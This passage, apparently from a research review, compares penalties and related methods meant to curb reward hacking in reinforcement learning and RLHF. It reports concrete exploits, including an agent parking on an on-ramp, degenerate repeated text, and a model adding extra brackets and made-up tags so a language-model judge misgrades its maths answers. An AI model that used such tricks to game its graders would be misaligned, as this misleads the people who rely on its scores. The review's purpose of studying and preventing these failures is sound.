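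Pan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to detect exploits. They compared each agent's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy and used the average distance over an episode as a warning sign. A good detector scores a bad policy above an acceptable one nearly every time, compared with half the time for guessing. The average distance, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, did so 53% of the time in the traffic task and 45% in the pandemic task. The gap between the largest and smallest distances within an episode, using a different measure, did so 71% and 88% of the time. The comparison covers only 23 traffic policies and 13 pandemic ones, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the result fits the earlier calculation for phantom crafting in Minecraft.

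### A bound based on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing differences in the occupancy measure, here a discounted count of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With μ for the trained policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ for the reference's, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

summed over all pairs of states and actions. Their main theorem states that

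(T_π − T₀)/σ_T ≥ (1/r) · [ (R_π − R₀)/σ_R − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

where T_π and R_π are the trained policy's average true and proxy rewards. In words:

- The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. This is what the designer wants and can't measure.
- The first term in the brackets is the improvement in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, which the designer can measure.
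- The last term is a deduction for moving away from the reference. It grows with the divergence and shrinks as the correlation r approaches 1.
- The factor 1/r converts a change in the proxy into a change in the true reward.

The short proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't. Under the reference policy, the second part has a variance of 1 − r². If the agent visits different situations, the average of the second part can rise by at most the square root of the product of this variance and the chi-squared divergence. Any gain in proxy reward beyond that maximum must come from an increase in the true reward.

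If the right side is above zero, the agent must have improved on the reference. Maximizing the right side amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R · √(1 − r²). The right side is zero for the reference itself, so a policy that truly maximizes it can't do worse than the reference and can't count as reward hacking.

The guaranteed improvement is often small. If r is 0.5 and the divergence is 1, the deduction is 0.87 standard deviations. A policy at that distance can't raise the proxy reward by more than 1, so the bound guarantees an improvement of at most 0.27. With r at 0.9, it guarantees at most 0.63. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The theorem applies only to policies that stay within the situations the reference visits at least occasionally, so it doesn't help when the good solution lies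 outside them.

The chi-squared divergence also penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than KL does. In the first section's worked example, raising the exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 gave a reverse KL of 2.8, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence is 15.8. The difference arises because chi-squared depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, while KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio.

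### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

A highway has too many possible states to list how often a policy visits each one, so Laidlaw and colleagues use estimates from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy and record the states and actions of each.
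2. Train the discriminator to judge which of the two policies produced a given state and action. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d = log(μ/μ₀), so exp(d) gives the ratio between the two occupancy measures.
3. Average exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's data to estimate χ², then lower the reward at each step by (λ/√χ²) · exp(d).
4. Update the policy on the adjusted reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

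When an agent parks on the on-ramp, the discriminator assigns a high ratio to states with the stationary car, which lowers the adjusted reward in just those states. A small change in action that doesn't lead to unusual states lowers the reward very little.

The exponential can make these estimates extremely large, so Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the adjustment and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without the limit, training failed with numerical errors. The limit weakens the link to the theorem, in which a state that the reference policy never visits makes the divergence infinite. With the limit, the penalty for such a state is capped, so a large enough reward could outweigh it. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller barely changed the results in these four tasks.

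### Actions or occupancy, KL or chi-squared

The new method compares occupancy instead of actions, and uses chi-squared divergence instead of the usual penalty's KL. Laidlaw and colleagues tested all four combinations of these choices. The next table restates their results on a scale where the reference policy scores 0% and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100%.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gridworld |
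|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on actions | 70% | 1% | −3% | 18% |
| Chi-squared on actions | 73% | 0% | −8% | 14% |
| KL on occupancy | 76% | 6% | 81% | 37% |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | 84% | 11% | 86% | 124% |

Changing to chi-squared while still penalizing actions made almost no difference. Most of the gain in the insulin task came from penalizing occupancy, as the argument about accumulating changes would predict. In the gridworld, the agent needed both changes. (For a language model that answers a single prompt, penalties on actions and on occupancy amount to the same thing.)

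The gridworld agent did better than an agent trained on the true reward, which was supposed to mark the upper limit. One likely reason is that its reference policy had learned from the true reward, so the penalty passed on information that the proxy lacked. Any good reference may do the same. For example, a policy cloned from real governments presumably reflects some political caution, even if nobody wrote it into the reward.

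In the pandemic task, no penalty came close to matching the agent trained on the true reward. The best result, 21%, came from a KL penalty on states alone. Perhaps the better lockdown strategies reach familiar situations through different decisions, which a penalty on states permits. The theorem covers penalties on states alone if the reward depends only on the state, but it doesn't cover KL penalties.

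Occupancy penalties also fail when the coefficient is wrong. In the insulin task, the formula for λ never gives a value above 0.05. At 0.05, the chi-squared occupancy penalty gave a median true reward of −113 thousand, well below the reference's −72.6 thousand. According to the theorem, a policy that bad must score below zero on the penalized objective, and the starting policy scored exactly zero. So training lowered the objective it was supposed to raise, which points to a problem in the estimates or the optimization. At 0.01, the same penalty gave the best result in this task.

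A very weak occupancy penalty was worse than none in the gridworld. Agents with the two lowest chi-squared coefficients earned about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 2.35 for no penalty. These agents probably started from random weights, so even a slight pull toward the reference may have helped them explore and find the sprinkler exploit.

### A better discriminator and a more cautious objective

Liu and colleagues point out that the original method updates its discriminator only a few times per round of training, which leaves the estimates inaccurate. When they repeated the traffic experiment, the agent still spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the reference policy apparently never reaches, where the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold. Training the discriminator more thoroughly halved that share but increased the running time from 5 hours to 10, and from 7 to 37 in the insulin task.

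They also object that the original method uses the true reward to pick its coefficient, and that its guarantee concerns one particular proxy. Their alternative trains the agent against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. This worst case has an exact formula, and the agent ends up maximizing

r · R_π − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − R_π²)

with the proxy rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. It looks much like the earlier objective, except that the deduction is smaller for a policy whose distance from the reference has bought it a high proxy reward. Liu and colleagues choose r by the agent's worst-case score, so they don't need the true reward, although r remains a guess about how good the proxy is.

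The table shows the true rewards from their experiments, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0.

| Task | Original method | Same method, better discriminator | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Gridworld | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

In the pandemic task, the original method earned less true reward than the reference policy, so by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition the agent was hacking its reward. The better discriminator fixed this, but it lowered the true reward in traffic and the gridworld, presumably because a more accurate penalty also restricts the agent more. The worst-case method shows a similar trade-off. It did far better than the original against the worst possible reward, which it trains for, but on the true reward it was clearly better only in the pandemic task.

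Some of those worst cases depend on unrealistic rewards. In the pandemic task, for example, one gave the original method a score of about −5 million on this scale. To address this, Liu and colleagues offer a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as infections and the severity of the rules. That version had the highest true reward of any method in the pandemic task, at 3.65, and nearly matched the original in traffic. But the designer has to know which features matter, and the version's worst-case score got worse when the true reward included a feature the designer had left out.

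### Repairing the reward instead

Every penalty in these experiments discourages the agent from exploiting the flaw in the reward but leaves the flaw in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to remove it. Their method trains an agent on the proxy reward, then asks a judge to compare pairs of episodes, one from this agent and one from the reference policy. If the judge prefers the reference policy's episode but the proxy ranks the agent's higher, the method learns a correction that lowers the reward for what the agent did. It then trains a new agent on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

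This method uses the reference policy as a contrast to expose the exploit, and doesn't limit how far the agent can move from it. This avoids one of the main limitations of penalizing departure, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue works only if the reference is good enough to begin with. Their method did as well as or better than the alternatives even with a randomly initialized reference. On the same four tasks, it outperformed training on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties.

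The comparison somewhat favors the repair method, because it receives information about the true reward that the penalized agents don't. The judge was a simulation that applied the true reward with some random error, and human judges comparing 20 days of insulin doses might make worse mistakes. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for longer than the method had during the repair eventually made the patient's health worse again.

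Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also combined their method of learning corrections with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In every task except traffic, the combination needed more comparisons to perform as well as the corrections alone. This would be expected if the corrections had already removed most of what the penalty guards against, so that the penalty mostly held the agent back.

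## Language models trained on learned reward models: both reasons in one penalty

Researchers wrote the proxy rewards for the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks by hand. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so language model developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the policy to score well on it. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still penalized KL divergence from a reference policy as of 2026.

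### Why a reward model is reliable only near its training text

To collect training data, researchers sample several answers to a prompt, often from the starting policy, and ask a person to pick the best. With two answers, the reward model r learns by minimizing

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on text that someone compared. The reward model will also give a score to a page of repeated adverbs, but no comparison ever corrected that score.

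This does little harm while the policy keeps writing the kind of text the labelers saw. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that if a reward model predicts well on samples from the starting policy, its scores should correlate with the true reward on those samples. But reinforcement learning searches for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As training optimizes the score more strongly, a larger share of the high-scoring answers are overrated.

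In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained one such reward model at OpenAI on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On news articles, which it had never seen in training, the larger version agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between labelers, so the change of subject alone did little damage. The model could also detect when a labeler's small edit had improved a summary, unless the edit made it shorter. It scored these shorter, better versions above the originals only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred them 76.4% of the time.

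A policy can exploit a bias like this. Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced their preference rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. Most of the improvement remained after this correction, and labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

### The reasons that the early papers gave

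In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used the penalty before large language models existed. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of composition, such as staying in key. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and keep its melodies varied. They also warned that "often the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted", so they had both of the reasons this report compares.

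Their experiment tested retention more than exploits. They measured what the network remembered by the average log-probability that the original network gave to the new melodies. Without the penalty it fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.026 per note, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The penalized versions stayed closer to the original, but the penalty rewards nearly the same quantity that they measured. Listeners heard only the original network and three penalized versions, so the study doesn't show whether the melodies from the unpenalized run sounded worse.

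In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the model did exploit the reward. It could score well by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues fixed the reward by subtracting points for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. Even then, the model trained with a penalty for departing from the reference network favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon was already very common in the reference network's output, so that penalty could do little to discourage it.

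Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They write that the KL term "has several purposes", including encouraging varied output and keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In two story-continuation tasks, it also defined part of the task. Labelers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty was supposed to keep it coherent and on topic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky similarly left traffic rules out of the reward and relied on human driving data to supply them.

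A short identity explains how one term can do several of these things:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + E_π[log π₀]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is high when its choices are varied, so this term discourages collapse. The other term is high when the policy writes text that is likely under the reference, which discourages unusual output that the reward model might overrate.

Ziegler and colleagues' samples suggest which part of the penalty mattered. They trained GPT-2 to continue stories so that a fixed classifier, built from product reviews, would rate the text as positive. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" It still wrote gibberish when an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, so the pull toward likely text was evidently essential. In Jaques and colleagues' study, listeners liked the music from a network trained without the entropy term about as much as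 music from the best network trained with it, although the network trained without it still chose notes with some randomness.

The gibberish looks more like an exploit than a lost skill, because the classifier's score rose as the policy moved away from the reference and the text became less natural. The flaw was using a classifier of product reviews to judge fiction, since it was not designed to penalize incoherence.

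Stiennon and colleagues, a year later, say the term "serves two purposes". It encourages exploration and deters collapse, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training. They don't mention keeping old skills as a purpose of the term. They addressed forgetting separately, by giving the value function its own network so that its updates could not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Baker and colleagues suspected similar early damage in Minecraft.

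### Fluent text that nobody wanted

The penalty can prevent gibberish without preventing every exploit. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize, using the penalty. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

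Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the reward model learned the labelers' preferences correctly, and the flaw was in the labels. Keeping the policy close to the reward model's training text doesn't fix flawed labels. Copying did make summaries more accurate, however. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Whether copying counts as an exploit depends on how much the designers cared about paraphrasing.

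A coding mistake gave a more alarming example. It reversed the sign of the reward, but it also caused a second reversal that kept the penalty pulling the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but because the penalty still worked, the output was fluent and, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad". The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem when it had finished.

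### How far a policy can go before it gets worse

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model by training policies with different KL coefficients and asking labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

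These curves are good evidence that staying near the reference policy prevents exploits, because people supplied the true measure. They don't show whether an explicit penalty works better than stopping training early.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared those options. Human labels are too expensive for hundreds of runs, so they used a larger reward model as the true, or "gold", measure. It labeled the comparisons on which they trained smaller proxy reward models, and afterward it scored the policies. They fitted formulas to the gold score as a function of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The one for reinforcement learning is

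G(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it learned from. If a and b are positive, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times larger. So a policy that continues to about 7.4 times the best KL divergence has lost everything it gained, and beyond that it is worse than if nobody had trained it.

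The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably change the gold score. A designer could therefore have reached about the same gold score by stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence.

Larger policies reached their highest gold score at about the same divergence as smaller ones, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. In the simulated tasks of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks exploited flaws that smaller ones did not. Gold scores don't reveal flaws that the gold reward model shares with the proxy, so the true gap may have been larger.

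A fixed coefficient is also an unreliable way to set the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference. They therefore adjusted the coefficient during training, raising it slightly when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, with the KL coefficient built into the loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true measure. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not prevent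 the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues included a language model in their study of misspecified rewards, again using a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained each version five times. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. The median after training was 9.16 without a penalty and 16.81 with the best KL coefficient. The chi-squared penalty gave a slightly higher median, 16.94, and less variation between runs.

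This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared a penalized run with an unpenalized one that had diverged much too far, while Gao and colleagues compared runs at equal divergence. The penalty is clearly better than training without any restraint, but that doesn't show it is better than stopping early.

The gain over the starting policy was also small, 0.44 points, compared with the 7.2 points that the unpenalized policy lost. Laidlaw and colleagues had no true-reward control for the language model, because they found that a policy trained for long enough could exploit the larger reward model too. The lack of a control weakens the case that a flaw in the proxy caused the whole drop, since collapse or instability might have contributed. That the larger model could be exploited is also a reason for caution about every experiment that treats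 a second reward model as the truth.

### InstructGPT: lost benchmark skills

The best-known test of skill retention in RLHF comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The developers trained GPT-3 on human preferences with a KL penalty for departing from their supervised model. Labelers liked the model's outputs, but its scores fell on public benchmarks, including reading comprehension tests.

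If the KL penalty preserves skills, a higher coefficient should have solved this. The developers tried one, and it lowered the reward without fully restoring the benchmark scores. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into reinforcement learning worked better. In the notation used here, Lambert gives the combined objective as

J = E[r − β · log(π/π₀)] + γ · E_pretraining[log π(x)]

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of the added term. Apart from a constant, the added term is a forward KL penalty, measured on text that the model doesn't meet during reinforcement learning.

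It closely resembles the stored-state penalty that Wołczyk and colleagues later tested. The ordinary penalty applies only to answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so raising its coefficient mostly restricts those answers and may do little for reading skills.

A designer who looked only at the human ratings would have had little reason to suspect these losses. Labelers significantly preferred both InstructGPT and a version trained without the pretraining text over GPT-3. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

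Later work has also weakened the retention argument. Lambert describes experiments by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned a navigation task with absolute directions and then had to use relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised its per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. Lambert's explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, which limits drift even without a penalty, as noted in the first section.

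The newer comparisons show that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on the same task, but they don't rule out forgetting when training against a reward model moves the policy far from its starting point. InstructGPT lost skills during reinforcement learning even with the penalty on.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail if the reward is unbounded and very large reward errors are common enough.

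An invented example shows why. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer from the reference policy by more than t points is 1/t², for t above 1. The trained policy behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks an answer overrated by more than a million points. The reference produces such answers one time in a trillion, but the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that rarity, and the trained policy picks them only one time in a thousand. The total divergence is about 0.02, while the average gain in proxy reward is about 2,000 points.

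Now suppose the tail is light, with the chance falling as e⁻ᵗ. A policy that diverges by the same amount in the same way can gain only about 0.03 points. In this case, a large gain in reward requires a large divergence and so brings a large penalty.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Stiennon and Gao and their colleagues saw.

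Light-tailed errors don't explain the decline either if they're independent of the true reward, because weakening the penalty should then keep helping. The decline most likely happens because real reward models' errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on summaries that are too long to be good. A bounded reward would solve the heavy-tail problem but wouldn't stop the errors from depending on quality.

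### When the reference is unsure what a person would do

Cohen and colleagues' objection, that a careful imitator stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, applies even when the reward is bounded.

Suppose that after some unprecedented event in a conversation, the reference gives one chance in a million to the idea that the person will now answer everything with the same short phrase. Call that behavior q, and its weight w. The reference's probability for any series of answers is then at least w times the probability under q, so

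KL(q ‖ π₀) ≤ log(1/w)

With w at one in a million, the total is at most 13.8, whether the conversation lasts ten replies or ten thousand. Each repetition raises the probability the reference assigns to the person really behaving this way, so the penalty for continuing falls toward zero. If the exploit earns 1 point per reply and the coefficient is 1, the reward it has earned exceeds the total penalty after 14 replies.

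For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed a divergence of 10 for story continuations of about 24 tokens. A limit of that size would prevent the behavior in this example, but a limit suited to long conversations might not. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar argument about long tasks, although their agent drifts slowly into a bad state, while the agent in this example makes one unlikely switch and then behaves consistently.

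The argument assumes that the reference updates its beliefs roughly as an ideal Bayesian predictor would, and that the agent is capable enough to find a simple, high-reward behavior and a way to make the reference uncertain. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues judged that language models were still too weak to show the failure in this form, although their training experiment produced results in line with the argument. They propose a more cautious reference that gives an action substantial probability only if every plausible account of the person's behavior does, and otherwise asks for help. This would prevent the failure in theory, but such a reference is much harder to build than an ordinary language model.

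*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes multiplying the penalty at each token by a measure of how certain the pretrained model was, which gives the policy more freedom where that model is unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems with numbers of different lengths. The pretrained model has little useful skill to preserve where it is unsure, and rewarding correct sums leaves nothing to exploit. With a learned reward, the same change would worsen the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, because it would loosen the penalty in the unfamiliar situations that worry them.

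### Gradient regularization and resetting the reference

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to guide the policy toward answers that the reward model scores accurately, even if those answers are far from the starting point. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, adding a strange tag to an answer barely changes its meaning, so the true reward should barely change either, and if the proxy reward jumps, it is probably wrong.

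Their method, gradient regularization, therefore penalizes steepness. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the network's weights alters the training loss fastest, and its length shows how steep the slope is. Each update has three steps:

1. Sample answers, score them and compute the gradient g₁.
2. Shift the weights a small distance ε along g₁ and compute the gradient again, using the same answers, to get g₂.
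3. Return to the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The difference between the gradients measures how the steepness is changing, so the update favors flatter regions. This adds little time because generating answers takes far longer than updating the weights. In one of the mathematics experiments, it increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

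The proof that links flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and neither assumption fits text well. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could be wrong over a broad, flat region and that their method might then encourage the exploit, though they didn't see this happen.

The same idea may explain why resetting the reference can produce a higher gold reward than weakening the penalty. As the first section explained, several rounds of training with resets should end at the same policy as one round with a proportionally weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with a coefficient of 0.3 and resets every 200 steps to training with a coefficient of 0.06 without resets. The two should match after five rounds. Their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

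The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum each time and doesn't account for how it gets there. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew sharply after each reset, then shrank as training continued past the point where the reward stopped rising. The reward model's error on the policy's answers shrank with it, so each new round began where the reward model was more accurate. Longer intervals between resets generally helped but took more computing time.

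On the Reddit summaries, the resets also gave a better tradeoff between gold reward and KL divergence than any fixed coefficient tested. So the curve that Gao and colleagues measured isn't a fixed limit for a given reward model, because two policies at the same distance from the reference can differ a good deal in how much they exploit the reward. Resets raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters and clearly improved two other models, but a fourth scored 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

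A second experiment compared the methods on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the final answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
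| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Every run used early stopping, including those without a penalty. At all three sizes, the KL penalty was still better than no penalty, which is evidence that it can do more than limit how far training goes. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence, but this experiment did not.

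The differences between the better methods are less certain. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process twice more for the middle-sized model, with new reward models. Win rates ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% for the KL penalty and from 28.3% to 40.2% for gradient regularization, so the starting model and reward model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets were the best method when the reward model was most accurate.

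### A control with a language model as judge

Ackermann and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the missing true-reward control. They trained models on school mathematics problems in two versions. In one, a small language model that could see the correct solution judged the answers, and in the other, a program checked them. Both versions added the same small rewards for format. The table gives the percentage of test problems the models solved.

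| Reward | Policy's size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Checking program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checking program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The larger policy's results clearly fit the pattern expected if the penalty suppresses exploits. Without a penalty, the policy almost stopped solving problems when it trained on the judge's scores, but did well when it trained on the program's. The task, the model and the skills it needed were the same in both cases, so forgetting alone can't explain the failure. In a similar run with the smaller policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to add extra brackets and made-up tags that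 caused the judge to misgrade its answers.

For the smaller policy, the KL penalty helped slightly with the judge, within the variation between runs, and lowered accuracy by 8 points with the checking program. Ackermann and colleagues hadn't tuned the penalty's coefficient for these problems, so a better value might have narrowed the gap with gradient regularization.

### A moving reference and a fixed anchor

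Image generators trained on learned rewards have the same problem, and some researchers in that field disagree with the case for a moving reference. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing random noise, to follow prompts more exactly and draw legible text. Recent methods for this kind of training continually move the reference toward the current policy, because a fixed one becomes a poor guide as training goes on. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the reference follows too closely, the policy can drift step by step into reward exploits.

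Ackermann and colleagues' resets avoided that, perhaps because the policy had 200 steps to settle before each reset. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the moving reference and add a KL penalty toward the original model. They report competitive rewards with less exploitation, which they checked using preference measures left out of training.

They also adjust this penalty according to the reward, so that the model can learn quickly at first but is less able to exploit flaws in the reward model later. VPT's penalty in Minecraft followed the opposite schedule, starting strong to protect skills and then fading.

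## Language models trained on checkable answers: what happened when the penalty was dropped

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace a learned reward model with a program. The language model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. A typical reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Many of these projects use GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, or a variant of it. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average. The original version also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model. Starting in 2025, several groups removed that penalty.

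### The groups that removed it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the clearest reason for dropping the penalty. They argue that in training on human preferences, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. A rule-based checker is just as accurate on unusual text, so they set the penalty's coefficient to zero, which also saves the memory and computing time that the reference model needs. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because they omitted the penalty throughout, the result shows that training can work without it, but not that it works better that way.

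Another of their findings suggests a further reason to drop the penalty. One base model averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question was in DeepSeek's prompt format. A penalty computed with that format would pull the policy toward a reference model that almost always fails.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. It considers the restriction unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from where it started. It mentions reward hacking separately, as the reason for using a checker instead of a reward model. DAPO scored 50% on the same competition, against 30% for plain GRPO. The paper adds five changes one at a time to explain the difference, but dropping the penalty isn't one of them.

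One of the five helps keep answers varied, which a penalty might otherwise have done. In the early GRPO runs, the answers in some groups became nearly identical, a form of collapse. Ordinary clipping makes this worse because, with a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round of updates, while a token at 90% is effectively unrestricted. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28%, which kept the answers more varied.

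Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. Their model outperformed DeepSeek's model trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base, in a tenth of the training steps. They restrained the policy in another way, by making only one update for each batch of fresh answers. They also left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because a program can't grade them reliably. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, the ablations in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* suggested that the penalty was unnecessary and limited the growth in answer length.

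The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares training with and without the penalty. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference until the divergence was near zero, presumably undoing some of what the policy had learned in the first stage. According to the survey, accuracy on the 2024 AIME then leveled off. The Skywork team trained its final model without the penalty.

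### The groups that kept it

The survey also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still improved substantially. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, kept a modified version of it. A later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer.

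*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same kind of reset but gives other reasons. In one run, scores on programming-contest problems suddenly dropped. In others, progress stopped as the divergence jumped. A penalty with resets can steady training, but because each reset makes the model's recent behavior the new anchor, it gives little lasting protection to a skill that only the original model had.

Other groups found they needed the penalty for stability. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 could prevent the collapse. As with DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, the formula for the best policy can't explain this effect, so the penalty must have helped by changing the path training took.

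*A Comedy of Estimators* found that the penalty stabilized asynchronous training with a coefficient of only 0.005. When the current policy generated the training answers, smaller coefficients gave better results.

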